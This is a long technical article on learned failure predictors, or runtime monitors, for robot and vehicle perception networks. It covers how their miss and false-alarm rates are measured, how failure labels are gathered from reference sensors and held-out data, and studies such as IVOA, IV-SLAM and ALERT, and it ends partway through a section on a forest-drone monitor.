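# Learned failure prediction and separate monitor networks for robot and vehicle perception

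## What a perception failure predictor does

A perception failure predictor is a machine-learning model that runs beside the perception system of a robot or vehicle and estimates, frame by frame, how likely that system is to be wrong. When this estimate crosses a threshold, the machine slows down, stops, calls for a human or switches to another sensor. Roboticists call the ability to predict such failures introspection, while safety engineers more often use the term "runtime monitor". The approach is appealing because perception now relies on deep neural networks, which learn from examples and have no written specification, so their developers cannot list in advance the scenes on which they will fail. A second model might catch those scenes as they occur. It helps less when it misses the same errors it is meant to catch, so developers often give it separate training data, a separate architecture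 or a separate sensor to try to avoid this.

### A missed pedestrian

A car with a forward camera may use an object detector, a network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. If a pedestrian steps out between parked vans in fog, the detector may miss the pedestrian and return an empty list. An empty list is also the correct output for an empty road, so the planning software receives the same data in both cases and keeps the car at speed.

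Detectors often miss people, at least in hard photographs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), the widely used detector YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in everyday pictures from the COCO benchmark. Many people in COCO are tiny or half-hidden, so this figure is a poor guide to how often a detector would miss someone crossing directly in front of a vehicle. But such failures do happen on roads. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, 2023) cites the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber vehicle failed to correctly detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle, and the pedestrian died.

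Their survey divides an automated driving system into sensing, perception and control. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors. Perception uses the data to estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, and control plans a path and steers. The detector in the example is part of perception. It is the monitored component, meaning the module whose errors the monitor is meant to predict. The monitor runs alongside the detector and, depending on the design, takes in the camera image, the detector's internal values, the detector's output or a combination of these. It returns one number, which at best indicates that the detector tends to miss people on a frame like this one, but it does not find the pedestrian itself.

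The fallback is what the vehicle does after an alarm. A car that drives with no human on standby (Level 4 automation) can carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, while a Level 3 car can hand control back to its driver. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that most monitoring studies end at the alarm and don't cover the fallback. They also point out that a handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. So even the response to a correct alarm can add risk, and a false alarm can add the same risk without any benefit.

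### Four outcomes

On each frame, the component is either right or wrong, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not. Suppose a test drive yields 10,000 frames, and the detector fails on 400 of them.

| | Monitor silent | Monitor alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Component right | Normal driving: 9,120 | False alarm: 480 |
| Component wrong | Silent failure: 100 | Caught failure: 300 |

The dangerous cell is the lower left. Zimmermann and colleagues use "silent failure" for any miss that a detector makes without warning. With a monitor on board the term needs a stricter sense, a failure of the component during which the monitor raises no alarm either. Its probability is a product:

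P(silent failure) = P(component fails) × P(monitor silent, given that the component fails)

In the example, that is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 100 frames in 10,000. The second factor is the conditional miss rate, the share of the component's failures for which the monitor raises no alarm. The main difficulty is that engineers must measure this rate on the component's own failures. A miss rate measured on a different detector's failures, in another set of hard images, may be much lower.

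The false alarm rate is the share of correctly handled frames on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 480 of 9,600, or 5%. Because correct frames far outnumber failures, these 480 false alarms make up most of the monitor's 780 alarms.

Both rates depend on where the engineers set the threshold. Sorting the same frames by the monitor's score makes the trade visible:

| Monitor's score | Component wrong | Component right |
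|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 480 |
| Middle | 60 | 1,440 |
| Low | 40 | 7,680 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 |

When only high scores trigger the alarm, the conditional miss rate is 25% and the false alarm rate is 5%, as above. When middle scores trigger it too, the conditional miss rate falls to 10% and the false alarm rate rises to 20%.

Most researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, a failed frame falls in a higher band than a successful one with probability 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80, or about 0.83. The two share a band with probability 0.14, so the AUROC is about 0.90. Many papers would present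 this as a strong result, but the monitor still misses a quarter of the failures at the stricter threshold.

Names for these quantities vary. Ferreira and colleagues call an input "positive" when the monitor rejects it, so their false negative rate is the conditional miss rate and their false positive rate is the false alarm rate. Their recall is what safety engineers call coverage, at least when only detection counts.

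### Three things it is not

The component's own confidence score is the obvious alternative to a failure predictor because it is already available, but it is of little use when a detector misses a pedestrian. The detector attaches scores to boxes, and it has returned no box for that pedestrian. The software may have discarded a candidate box because its score was too low, or there may have been no candidate. Where a score does exist, it is often too high. Most classifiers produce it with softmax, a function that rescales a network's final values so that they sum to one, and Ferreira and colleagues stress that this normalisation step was not designed to yield meaningful probabilities. A failure predictor may take confidence scores as part of its input, but its developers train it on failure labels, records of whether the component failed on each past input, so it can learn which patterns of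 scores go with mistakes.

Out-of-distribution detection is more easily confused with failure prediction, because the tools look alike and authors often use the terms loosely. It flags inputs that look unlike the training data, whether or not the component fails on them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference formally. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which its answer is correct, and a perfect monitor outputs 0 inside the scope and 1 everywhere else. This target is specific to the model and changes if someone swaps in another network, while the target of a perfect out-of-distribution detector depends only on the task and the training data.

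In their brightness example, an image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures, and on 80.4% after the researchers brightened the pictures by a factor of two. A detector that flagged every brightened picture as unfamiliar, and no ordinary ones, would reject about four correct answers for each error it caught. It would also miss every error on the ordinary pictures, where the classifier was wrong 6.3% of the time. The researchers then compared six monitors across 54 pairings of network and unfamiliar dataset, and concluded that ranking monitors by out-of-distribution performance does not identify the best detector of errors.

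Those were small image classifiers, and the result is now four years old, but later work has not closed the gap. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many of these methods do not measure unfamiliarity properly. Some measure uncertainty instead, others measure distance in a network's feature space, and larger models and datasets do not fix the problem. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that novelty predicted failures on driving data, but less well than a small model trained on failure labels. They tried to predict the frames on which a network that draws lane maps from camera images placed the lanes badly. A novelty score on the network's bird's-eye-view features reached an AUROC of 0.729, while the trained model, using the same features, reached 0.773.

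A redundant second detector also returns a list of objects, so it may supply a pedestrian that the first one missed, which a failure predictor cannot do. But if the two lists disagree, the disagreement does not show which is wrong, and someone has to write the rule that compares them. If both detectors miss the pedestrian, they agree and the comparison misses the error. Yatbaz and colleagues list this weakness for methods that look for inconsistency between algorithms or sensors. A failure predictor's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to learn that the detector does badly on frames like this one, without locating anyone in them. Whether that is enough to stop it missing the same frames has to be measured.

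### From robot introspection to a separate model

The term "introspection" entered robotics through research on robots that explore mines and tunnels. In *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, Morris (2007) built a framework that let an underground robot track its own operating state so it could cope with hardware failures, surprises in the environment and false assumptions in its software. The thesis set perception aside because it considered the problem well understood and already being addressed by other researchers. Within a few years, perception had become the main subject of introspection research.

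In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues at Oxford trained five classifiers to recognise traffic lights. The classifiers performed similarly by the usual measures: each found between 91% and 93% of the lights in a held-out test, and at least 96% of each one's detections were correct. But in one image window where all five missed the light, two were unsure and three were confident. The two unsure ones were Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many plausible boundaries between the classes instead of committing to one. The group called this ability to be unsure when wrong introspective capacity and measured it with normalised entropy, which runs from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even split. On one type of road sign that the classifiers had never seen, normalised entropy averaged 0.504 for a Gaussian process classifier and 0.015 for a boosted ensemble.

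In the same year, *Driven Learning for Driving* (Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, 2013) used the classifier's uncertainty to choose which data a human should label. A fuller study, *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, 2015), added pedestrians and cars and used the scores to decide whether the robot should stop or go. The robot picks the action with the lowest expected penalty, and the researchers raised the penalty for a missed object from 1 to ten million. Even a very high penalty does not make every classifier careful, because the rule weights each penalty by the classifier's own probability. If the classifier is nearly certain of a wrong answer, the robot will still act on it at almost any penalty. The study also shows that caution can make a method look better than it is, since random forests did well on this test partly because they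 were seldom confident, even when they were correct.

In all of this work, introspection was a property of the classifier's own score. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) introduced a second model, which predicted failures from the camera images without using the component's output. Deep networks have since replaced the classifiers of the Oxford studies in most vehicle perception, and overconfidence is still a common complaint.

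### Sorting monitors by what they read

Surveys classify failure predictors in different ways. Yatbaz and colleagues group them first by the task of the monitored component, such as classification or object detection, and then by method. The four families of methods use confidence or uncertainty, estimate a performance measure such as accuracy, look for inconsistencies, or compare the current input with stored past experience. These families overlap in practice. A separately trained network that estimates a classifier's confidence belongs to the first family, while a very similar network that predicts whether the classifier is right belongs to the second.

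*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they use the monitored network's inputs, internal representations or outputs. The paper covers less than its title suggests, because it excludes auxiliary networks trained on past successes and failures, a category that includes most learned failure predictors. Only three of the sixteen methods in its overview table are listed as detecting the network's ordinary mistakes. The grouping still works well for learned failure predictors. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the runtime monitoring guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, makes a closely similar distinction between the input, the output and the "situation representation" inside the model.

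Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose a competing scheme in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sorting monitors by the threat they address. One kind checks that the system is within its specified operating conditions, another that the input resembles the training data, and a third that the model is behaving normally on that input. The scheme helps engineers write requirements but is less useful for comparing monitors because, as they acknowledge, the same technique can often serve the second or third purpose.

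Classifying monitors by what they read is more useful for judging whether a monitor will fail together with its component, because what it reads determines what the two share. A monitor that reads the raw sensor input shares the sensor and any fog in front of it. One that reads the component's activations, the values its internal layers compute, also loses any information those layers have discarded, and one that reads only the outputs has even less information. Ferreira and colleagues add a fourth group, data from a source outside the monitored network, such as a second camera or a laser scanner. The features of a separately trained model also belong in this group, and Zimmermann and colleagues combine such features with the detector's own activations.

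A monitor with more access to a network's internals does not always predict failures better. On the lane-mapping network, Advani and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.780 with a monitor that used internal features and 0.825 with one that used only the predicted lanes and their confidence scores. Adding the internal features to the second monitor's inputs did not measurably improve its predictions.

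## Defining failure and collecting labelled examples

Developers have to decide what a monitor should predict before they choose its inputs. They also need a failure label for every training input. A monitor can only learn the failures that its labels mark. If the labels are wrong, a test that takes its labels from the same source will not reveal the problem.

### What counts as a failure

A label can apply to a whole frame, a region of the image or a stretch of time. Region labels show where the failure is, but a car deciding whether to brake needs one answer per frame, so a developer who labels regions also has to write a rule for combining them. The label also depends on the criterion used to separate failure from success.

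Suppose an image shows one pedestrian on a crossing just ahead, another on the pavement, and a third, small in the image, far down the road. The detector finds the two nearer people but misses the third. The frame is a failure if failure means "any person missed", but a success if failure means "fewer than half of the people found", because the detector found two of the three.

A developer could also ask whether the error led to a wrong plan. Here it did not, since the car has to brake for the person on the crossing anyway. If the detector had missed that person and found the other two, the answer would change:

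| Criterion for failure | Detector misses the distant pedestrian | Detector misses the pedestrian on the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Any person missed | Failure | Failure |
| Fewer than half found | Success | Success |
| Car makes a wrong plan | Success | Failure |

A score that counts people gives each person the same weight, so the "fewer than half" label stays the same even when the detector misses the one person the car might hit. Zimmermann and colleagues make the cautious choice of basing their labels on missed people. The plan criterion is closest to what matters for safety, but it takes more work because the developer has to run the planner twice, once on the detector's output and once on the true scene. A new planner or a higher speed can also change the labels.

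The criterion also determines how common failures are. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in COCO pictures. If it found each person independently with that probability, it would miss somebody in 73% of pictures with three people but find fewer than half of them in only 29%. Real misses cluster, because darkness or fog affects everyone in the picture, so the true figures would differ. If missing one person counts as a failure, most crowded frames are failures, and a monitor could score quite well just by recognising crowds.

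Some developers give the same label to every image from one operating condition. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built a monitor for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They added artificial haze and blur to the network's 4,110 test images, combining five levels of each, including zero, to make 25 versions of the test set. They measured the network's accuracy on each version and labelled all its images according to the result. The label was normal driving for accuracy above 70%, a limited top speed for 40% to 70%, and stopping or handing over to a human for anything lower. Fifteen versions fell into the normal group, seven into the limited-speed group and three into the lowest.

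The monitor chose the right group for 92% of images, while a monitor that always answered "normal" would have scored 60%. But these labels hold little information about individual mistakes. If the network's accuracy on some version is 75%, it misreads a quarter of the signs, yet those signs are all labelled "normal". So the monitor learns to recognise haze and blur, which is useful for choosing a speed but won't catch a misread sign on a clear day. The 92% probably also overstates the monitor's accuracy, because the researchers pooled and shuffled the images before splitting them, so the same sign could appear in both the training and the test data with different amounts of haze.

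Vardal and colleagues point out that boundaries other than 70% and 40% could make the monitor miss more high-risk outputs or raise more false warnings. These boundaries act much like an alarm threshold, but the developers fix them before training, so changing them later means relabelling the data and training again.

### How far ahead the prediction must come

Most failure labels concern the current frame, and whether that gives enough warning depends on speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop. An alarm comes in time if the detector is missing a pedestrian 40 metres away, but if the detector only loses the pedestrian at 10 metres, even a correct alarm comes too late for the car to stop.

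A developer can also label the moments before a failure so that the monitor warns earlier. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) did this for a wheeled robot in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* by marking suspicious image patches as failure-related if they appeared within a fixed time window before the robot's navigation failed. A longer window gives more warning, but it also includes more frames on which nothing was wrong yet, so the monitor learns to raise alarms on harmless scenes.

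Windows also inflate the number of examples. At 30 frames per second, a two-second window produces 60 positive frames from one collision, nearly all alike. A data set with 6,000 such frames may contain only 100 collisions, and the number of collisions is a better guide to how much the monitor can learn.

Vardal and colleagues suggest requiring several high-risk inputs before the monitor issues a warning, because a single wrong output may not affect the vehicle. This smoothing should reduce false alarms, but each extra frame delays correct warnings.

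### Labels from a second sensor

Labelling failures by hand is slow because a good component fails on few frames, and 10,000 frames at 30 frames per second cover less than six minutes of driving. Several robotics groups have therefore let the robot produce its own labels, usually by comparing the component's output with a more reliable source that is available during training. The systems described here date from 2019 to 2023, so their accuracy figures are out of date, and current networks would fail on different scenes. The labelling methods matter more because they don't depend on the network, and monitors built in 2026, such as the one by Advani and colleagues, still need failure labels.

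In *IVOA* (2019), Rabiee and Biswas equipped a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, with two cameras and a Kinect depth camera. They monitored JPP-C, a stereo obstacle detector that compares the views from the two cameras to check whether the ground ahead is clear. The Kinect measures depth with infrared light. The robot needs it only for training, so a company could put the expensive sensor on a few robots and copy the trained monitor to the rest.

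The abstract describes the labels as coming from differences between plans, one made from vision and one from the depth sensor. The algorithm itself is simpler. It takes a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot and asks both systems whether each point is free of obstacles within a radius of 10 cm. It then finds where the point appears in the left camera's image, cuts out the patch around it and gives the patch one of four labels:

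| | Stereo finds the point clear | Stereo finds an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Kinect finds the point clear** | True negative | False positive |
| **Kinect finds an obstacle** | False negative | True positive |

A false negative can cause a collision, while a false positive makes the robot stop or swerve unnecessarily. The monitor is a convolutional network, the standard type for images, that predicts which of the four labels a patch will get.

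The robot drove more than 1.4 km, indoors and outdoors, on surfaces from carpet to wet asphalt, producing about 120,000 frames and 6 million labelled patches. Rabiee and Biswas split the data by whole driving sessions so that near-identical neighbouring frames could not end up in different sets. They had no competing failure predictor as a baseline, so they tested whether the monitor's uncertainty estimates were useful. When they dropped the 30% of test cases where the monitor's uncertainty was highest, its accuracy, averaged over the four labels, rose by 6% to more than 96%. But this average mixes failures with successes, so it does not give the miss rate among actual failures, and a moving robot cannot drop difficult cases.

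Rabiee and Biswas also relabelled the data for a second stereo method, ELAS, and trained a new monitor. In one scene, JPP-C missed a textureless wall that ELAS detected, and each method's monitor correctly predicted how that method would perform. An out-of-distribution detector would have given the same output for both methods.

### Labels from consistency over time

A robot can also check its perception against what it learns a moment later. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) applied this to visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which works out a camera's position while building a map of its surroundings. A SLAM program picks distinctive points in each image, matches them with points in earlier images, and looks for the map and camera positions that best fit all the matches. It can then compute each point's reprojection error, the distance between where the point appears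 in the image and where it should appear according to the map.

This error is the training label. It tends to be small for a sharp corner on a building and large for a point on the edge of the robot's moving shadow. Because the program measures errors only at scattered points, Rabiee and Biswas interpolated between them to get a map of expected error over the image, and ignored the areas where the interpolation was too uncertain. They then trained a network to predict this map from the image alone.

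A laser scanner (lidar) has a smaller role here than the Kinect has in IVOA. It provides a second estimate of the robot's position, and if the two estimates disagree too much, the frame gets no label, because reprojection errors computed from a wrong position are meaningless. But this also removes the frames on which SLAM did worst, which should be the most useful for training a failure monitor.

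Rabiee and Biswas answer this objection in a later paper, *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023). They argue that the monitor doesn't need many examples of catastrophic failure, because these failures often build up from small, common errors. For example, a few bad points on a shadow do no harm when the rest of the image is good, but the robot gets lost when most of its points lie on the shadow. By then, the monitor has already had many examples of shadows to learn from. This argument is convincing for SLAM, where errors accumulate, but less so for a detector that misses a pedestrian without making a smaller error first.

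IV-SLAM uses the predicted errors to take fewer points from unreliable regions and to give those points less weight, rather than to raise an alarm. Rabiee and Biswas built it on ORB-SLAM, a widely used program, and compared the two. On data from a Jackal robot that drove more than 7 km around a university campus in a week, IV-SLAM increased the mean distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres and reduced the error in estimated movement from 9.2% to 5.9%. On data from a simulated car that drove more than 60 km in varied weather, it increased the mean distance between failures from 313 to 450 metres.

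These gains depend on difficult conditions. On KITTI, a standard driving benchmark where ORB-SLAM never lost track, both programs had the same average error of 0.77%. In two of the simulated drives, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM because it had rejected the unreliable points on the asphalt and could not find enough others to replace them during fast turns.

### A general method, tested on a neural network

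*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* combines these ideas into a general method that gets labels from agreement between sensors and agreement between estimates made at different times. It also includes a test on a neural network component, GA-Net, which estimates depth from a pair of images. The two earlier systems had no such test. In simulation the true depth is known, so a pixel counts as a failure if its estimated depth is wrong by more than 1 metre.

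Rabiee and Biswas compared their separate monitor with two common ways of estimating uncertainty from the component itself. They trained an ensemble of three copies of the network and treated disagreement between the copies as uncertainty. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran one network three times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. They tuned both methods on the training data.

They report a recall of 0.87 for the separate monitor in the city where it was trained, but this can't be the share of failures caught. An untuned version of dropout that predicted almost no failures still has a recall of 0.50 in the same comparison, which makes sense only if the figure is an average of two recalls, one for failed pixels and one for correct pixels. Solving the reported averages for the two groups gives these approximate rates:

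| Method | City: failures caught | City: false alarms | New neighbourhood: failures caught | New neighbourhood: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | 80% | 5% | 74% | 11% |
| Ensemble | 74% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| Dropout | 67% | 7% | 72% | 9% |

In the city, where GA-Net failed on about 2.5% of pixels, the separate monitor caught the most failures. GA-Net's failure rate nearly doubled in a neighbourhood new to both it and the monitor. The separate monitor still caught slightly more failures than the ensemble there, but with almost twice as many false alarms. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only 17 milliseconds and 17 megabytes of graphics memory per prediction, compared with 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes for the ensemble. These rates are all per pixel, so a vehicle would still need a rule for deciding when a whole frame has failed.

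Rabiee and Biswas also discuss whether the monitor is likely to fail when the component does, since both are learned models that receive the same images. They answer that the monitor's task is easier. A dark image may hold too little information for estimating depth, but a network can still recognise that it is dark. This is plausible for errors that come from poor images, but it does not cover errors that come from gaps in the training data, where an object may look clear and neither network has learned that it is a problem. The paper does not measure how often the two fail together.

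### From perception errors to failed journeys

A perception error doesn't always matter to the robot's task. The stereo system may misjudge the depth of a ceiling without any effect on the route. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues wanted to predict failures of the whole journey, and these are too rare to train a large image classifier on. They split the problem into two parts:

P(navigation fails | image) = ∫ P(navigation fails | φ) × P(φ | image) dφ

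Here φ stands for features associated with perception errors. An IVOA-style monitor, trained on plentiful labels from a depth camera, extracts them by picking out the image patches where the depth estimate is probably wrong and discarding the rest. A second model, the competence predictor, then estimates whether these patches will lead to a navigation failure. It must be trained on the rare navigation-failure labels, but its task is much smaller.

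A human operator provides the rare labels by signalling when the robot's navigation fails. A driver's interventions can label a road vehicle's failures in a similar way. The researchers distinguished catastrophic failures, such as collisions, from failures that a human can fix, such as a robot stuck in front of an obstacle that isn't there. The competence predictor consists of two networks. One processes all the suspicious patches together, and the other processes each patch separately. The predictor predicts a failure only if the outputs of both networks indicate one.

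The robot used the predictions to choose its route, lowering its estimate of success for any path segment where the predictor predicted failure. Rabiee and colleagues compared this with a "frequentist" planner, which counts past failures on each segment and learns to avoid segments with many. They tested both on a simulated car and on a Clearpath Husky, a larger wheeled robot, in an indoor maze and on a whole floor of a building. None of the test sites had appeared in training.

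| Test | Tasks | Completed with introspection | Completed with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 60 m² | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Building floor, over 400 m² | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% |

In simulation, the figures for avoided failures imply 3 navigation failures with introspection and 17 with failure counts. The failure-count baseline is at a disadvantage in a new building because it has to fail somewhere before it can avoid that place. A fairer test compares the two-part design with a single network trained to predict navigation failures directly from the full image. They did about equally well in the environment they had trained in, but the two-part design was clearly better in a new one.

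Rabiee and colleagues found that the predictor recognised each type of navigation failure more than 70% of the time in a new simulated environment, so abundant labels for perception errors helped it generalise. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples.

### Labels must come from held-out predictions

Failure labels made from the component's own training images, which are already annotated, include too few errors because the component has learned those answers. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. It was right on 95.56% of its training images but on only 65.96% of images held out from training, or about 44 errors per 1,000 images compared with 340. A monitor trained on the first set would learn an error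 rate almost eight times too low.

The errors that remain after training also differ in kind from those on new images. They are often odd cases, such as wrongly annotated or barely recognisable images. The ordinary mistakes that the network would make on new images are largely missing, because it has memorised the training answers. The monitor therefore learns from an unrepresentative sample of failures, and lowering its threshold won't fix that.

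Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, make the same point about a closely related method, in which an "error predictor" learns to estimate how large another model's error will be on each input. They warn that training it on errors from the model's own training data would generally lead it to underestimate uncertainty. Their basic procedure is to run the finished model on validation inputs it has never seen, record each error, and train the error predictor on those records. They also subtract the part of the error that no model could avoid, because they want to know where more data would help. A failure monitor should skip that step, since an unavoidable error can still cause a crash.

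*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* has this problem in its GA-Net experiment, which trained both GA-Net and its monitor on the same part of the city data. The monitor still worked reasonably well, but the paper reports no version trained on held-out labels, so it is unclear how much the shared data hurt the monitor.

Simply setting some data aside can backfire, however. Corbière and colleagues tried training their monitor on a held-out 10% of the data instead of the training set, and it got worse in five cases out of six. The measure in this table is the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is higher when the monitor ranks errors above correct answers:

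| Data set and network | Labels from training set | Labels from held-out 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), simple network | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| CamVid (road scenes) | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The held-out sets were small and the networks were accurate, so there were few errors to learn from. The only improvement came on CIFAR-100, where the gap between training and held-out accuracy was large. Their monitor also depended less on actual errors than most do, because it learned to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, which varies even among correct answers. A monitor trained on yes-or-no labels would probably be affected more by a shortage of failures.

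Cross-fitting gets around this shortage by giving every training image a held-out label. For a vehicle, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Divide the annotated drives into five groups. Keep each drive whole, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a frame is not really held out if its neighbour is in the training data.
2. Train a copy of the component on four of the groups.
3. Run this copy on the remaining group and record, by the chosen criterion, where it fails.
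4. Repeat until each group has been the one left out, and pool the labels.
5. Train the monitor on the pooled labels, and train the final component on all five groups.
6. Test the final component and the monitor together on further drives that neither has seen.

Lahlou and colleagues use a variant of this when they have no data to spare. They split the data at random, train on all parts but one, record the errors on the part left out, and repeat with new splits until they have enough examples.

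Cross-fitting takes six training runs instead of one, which is a lot for a large network. The labels come from five copies, each trained on less data than the final component, so they will tend to contain slightly too many failures. Two copies of a network can also store the same information in different internal units, so a monitor that takes the copies' activations as input during training may not work on those of the final component. Such a monitor needs to be trained, at least in a last round, on drives held out from the final component's training.

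### When the reference fails too

Held-out labels are still only as accurate as the reference used to produce them. In IVOA the reference was the Kinect, and strong sunlight interferes with its infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas collected outdoor training data only when there was little sun. This kept bad readings out of the labels, but it also gave the monitor few examples of how a low sun and hard shadows affect the stereo cameras.

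Wrong labels are worse than missing ones because they train the monitor to make errors. Suppose a stereo system and the depth sensor used as its reference both miss a glass door. The labelling procedure records a true negative, and the monitor learns to treat glass doors as safe. If the depth sensor misses an obstacle that the stereo system detected, the procedure records a false positive, and the monitor learns to flag a correct output as a failure.

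Testing against the same reference will hide the first of these errors. In the earlier example, a component fails on 400 out of 10,000 frames. If the reference fails in the same way on 100 of those 400, the labels contain only 300 failures. Suppose the monitor catches 270 of the labelled failures and, as it was trained to, raises no alarm on the 100 frames where the reference also failed. Its measured conditional miss rate is then 10%, but its true rate is 130 out of 400, or 32.5%.

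How much this matters depends on what the reference shares with the component. Rabiee and Biswas recommend lidar as the ideal reference for depth. Unlike stereo, lidar doesn't rely on visible texture. For robots without lidar, they suggest a slow, accurate program that reconstructs the scene offline from the same camera images. That program may correct many of the component's mistakes, but it can't recover a pedestrian hidden from the camera by fog. Checking for consistency over time has a similar weakness, because an error that repeats in every frame looks consistent.

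One remedy is to leave a label blank where the reference is unreliable, as IV-SLAM does when the lidar and camera positions disagree. This works only if the error can be detected, and the sensors may not disagree when both miss the same glass door. For such cases developers need a third source, such as a sensor that works on a different principle, or a person who checks a sample of frames from conditions in which the reference is known to be unreliable. The sample should include frames labelled as successes, because failures shared by both sensors are labelled that way.

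## Predicting failure from the sensor input alone

The simplest kind of monitor takes the same camera image as the component and learns from past failures which images the component handles badly. Developers have to run the component to collect failure labels, but the finished monitor needs only the image. IVOA, the stereo monitor that learned from a depth camera, works this way, though the idea is older.

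### ALERT

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) called their monitor ALERT in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*. They argued, as Rabiee and Biswas later did, that a second model may recognise that an image is difficult even when the component it monitors can't find the right answer.

ALERT describes each image with 14 standard sets of features, such as colour, texture and edge direction. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples, learns from these features to separate the component's failures from its successes. If the component's accuracy is a number rather than a yes or no, a regression version of the SVM predicts the number. The researchers used the same features for several unrelated components, including programs that label every pixel of an image, work out a camera's orientation from the lines in a room, and predict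 how memorable a photograph is.

ALERT predicted failures better than chance for all of these components. Some of them had their own confidence measures, which often predicted failures better than ALERT did. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone, so the image features held some information that the component's confidence lacked.

The memorability test offers weak early evidence on whether a monitor's errors are independent of the component's. The component in that test already used many of the same image features as ALERT, and ALERT's predictions improved on chance by less than in the other tests. The tests differed in other ways too, but the result is consistent with a monitor adding less when it uses the same information as the component.

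Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that predicts a component's errors can't always be used to improve the component. Knowing that a pixel labelling is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, because an image has an enormous number of possible labellings. Some components also involve no learning, so there is nothing to retrain. The argument is weaker for a component with a yes-or-no output, since a confident prediction of error then amounts to the opposite answer. For these components, Zhang and colleagues suggest using ALERT to identify images on which no answer can be trusted, such as a black-and-white photograph when the question is whether something is red.

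The researchers also worked out when such warnings are useful. A system earned 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. In each of six tests, ALERT helped only when the penalty was within a certain range. The widest range was 0.14 to 9 points, and the narrowest was 0.41 to 0.67. Above that range, the penalties for the few failures that ALERT missed were so large that the system scored best by never answering. If one correct frame earns 1 point, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian should be far more than 9, so by this measure none of the six monitors would have justified letting a vehicle move. The researchers had defined failure so that the components failed on about a third of the images. A more accurate component would do better, but a monitor for a vehicle still has to miss very few failures.

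### A failure predictor for a forest drone

Daftry and colleagues applied the idea to a small drone that flew between trees using one forward-facing camera. The drone sent its images to a computer on the ground, which estimated depth from how the scene changed between frames. A planner then used the depth map to choose among 78 paths, each 5 metres long.

Their monitor has two convolutional streams, each laid out like AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. One stream takes the current image. The other takes optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture has moved between frames, which helps the monitor detect fast rotation. Another layer merges the two streams into one list of features, which a linear SVM turns into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less reliable images. There was too little drone data to train such a network from scratch, so the researchers first trained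 the image stream on a large collection of labelled photographs and the flow stream on videos of human actions.

The training target was the fraction of the 78 paths that the component judged correctly. A pair of stereo cameras, mounted alongside the drone's own camera, supplied the reference depth. For each frame, the researchers worked out which paths would end in a collision, once from the component's depth map and once from the stereo depth. If the two results agreed on 70 paths, the target was 70/78, or about 0.90.

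This ties the label to the drone's task, but every path counts equally. If the component gets 77 of the 78 paths right, the target is 0.99, even though the planner may pick the misclassified path. Marking a clear path as blocked also lowers the target as much as marking a blocked path as clear.

The data set contained 60,000 images from several places in summer and winter, or about 50 minutes of video at the stereo camera's 20 frames per second. The researchers trained on 50,000 images and kept 10,000 for validation. They split the images by continuous sequence rather than at random, as with the IVOA data.

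### The error-versus-failure-rate curve

Daftry and colleagues scored their monitor with a curve adapted from ALERT. The curve shows the component's average error on the images that the monitor rates as most reliable. Its horizontal axis is labelled "failure rate", which the paper defines as the share of images that the system rejects but calculates as the share that it keeps.

Suppose a monitor has scored ten images, and a stereo camera has measured the component's depth error on each:

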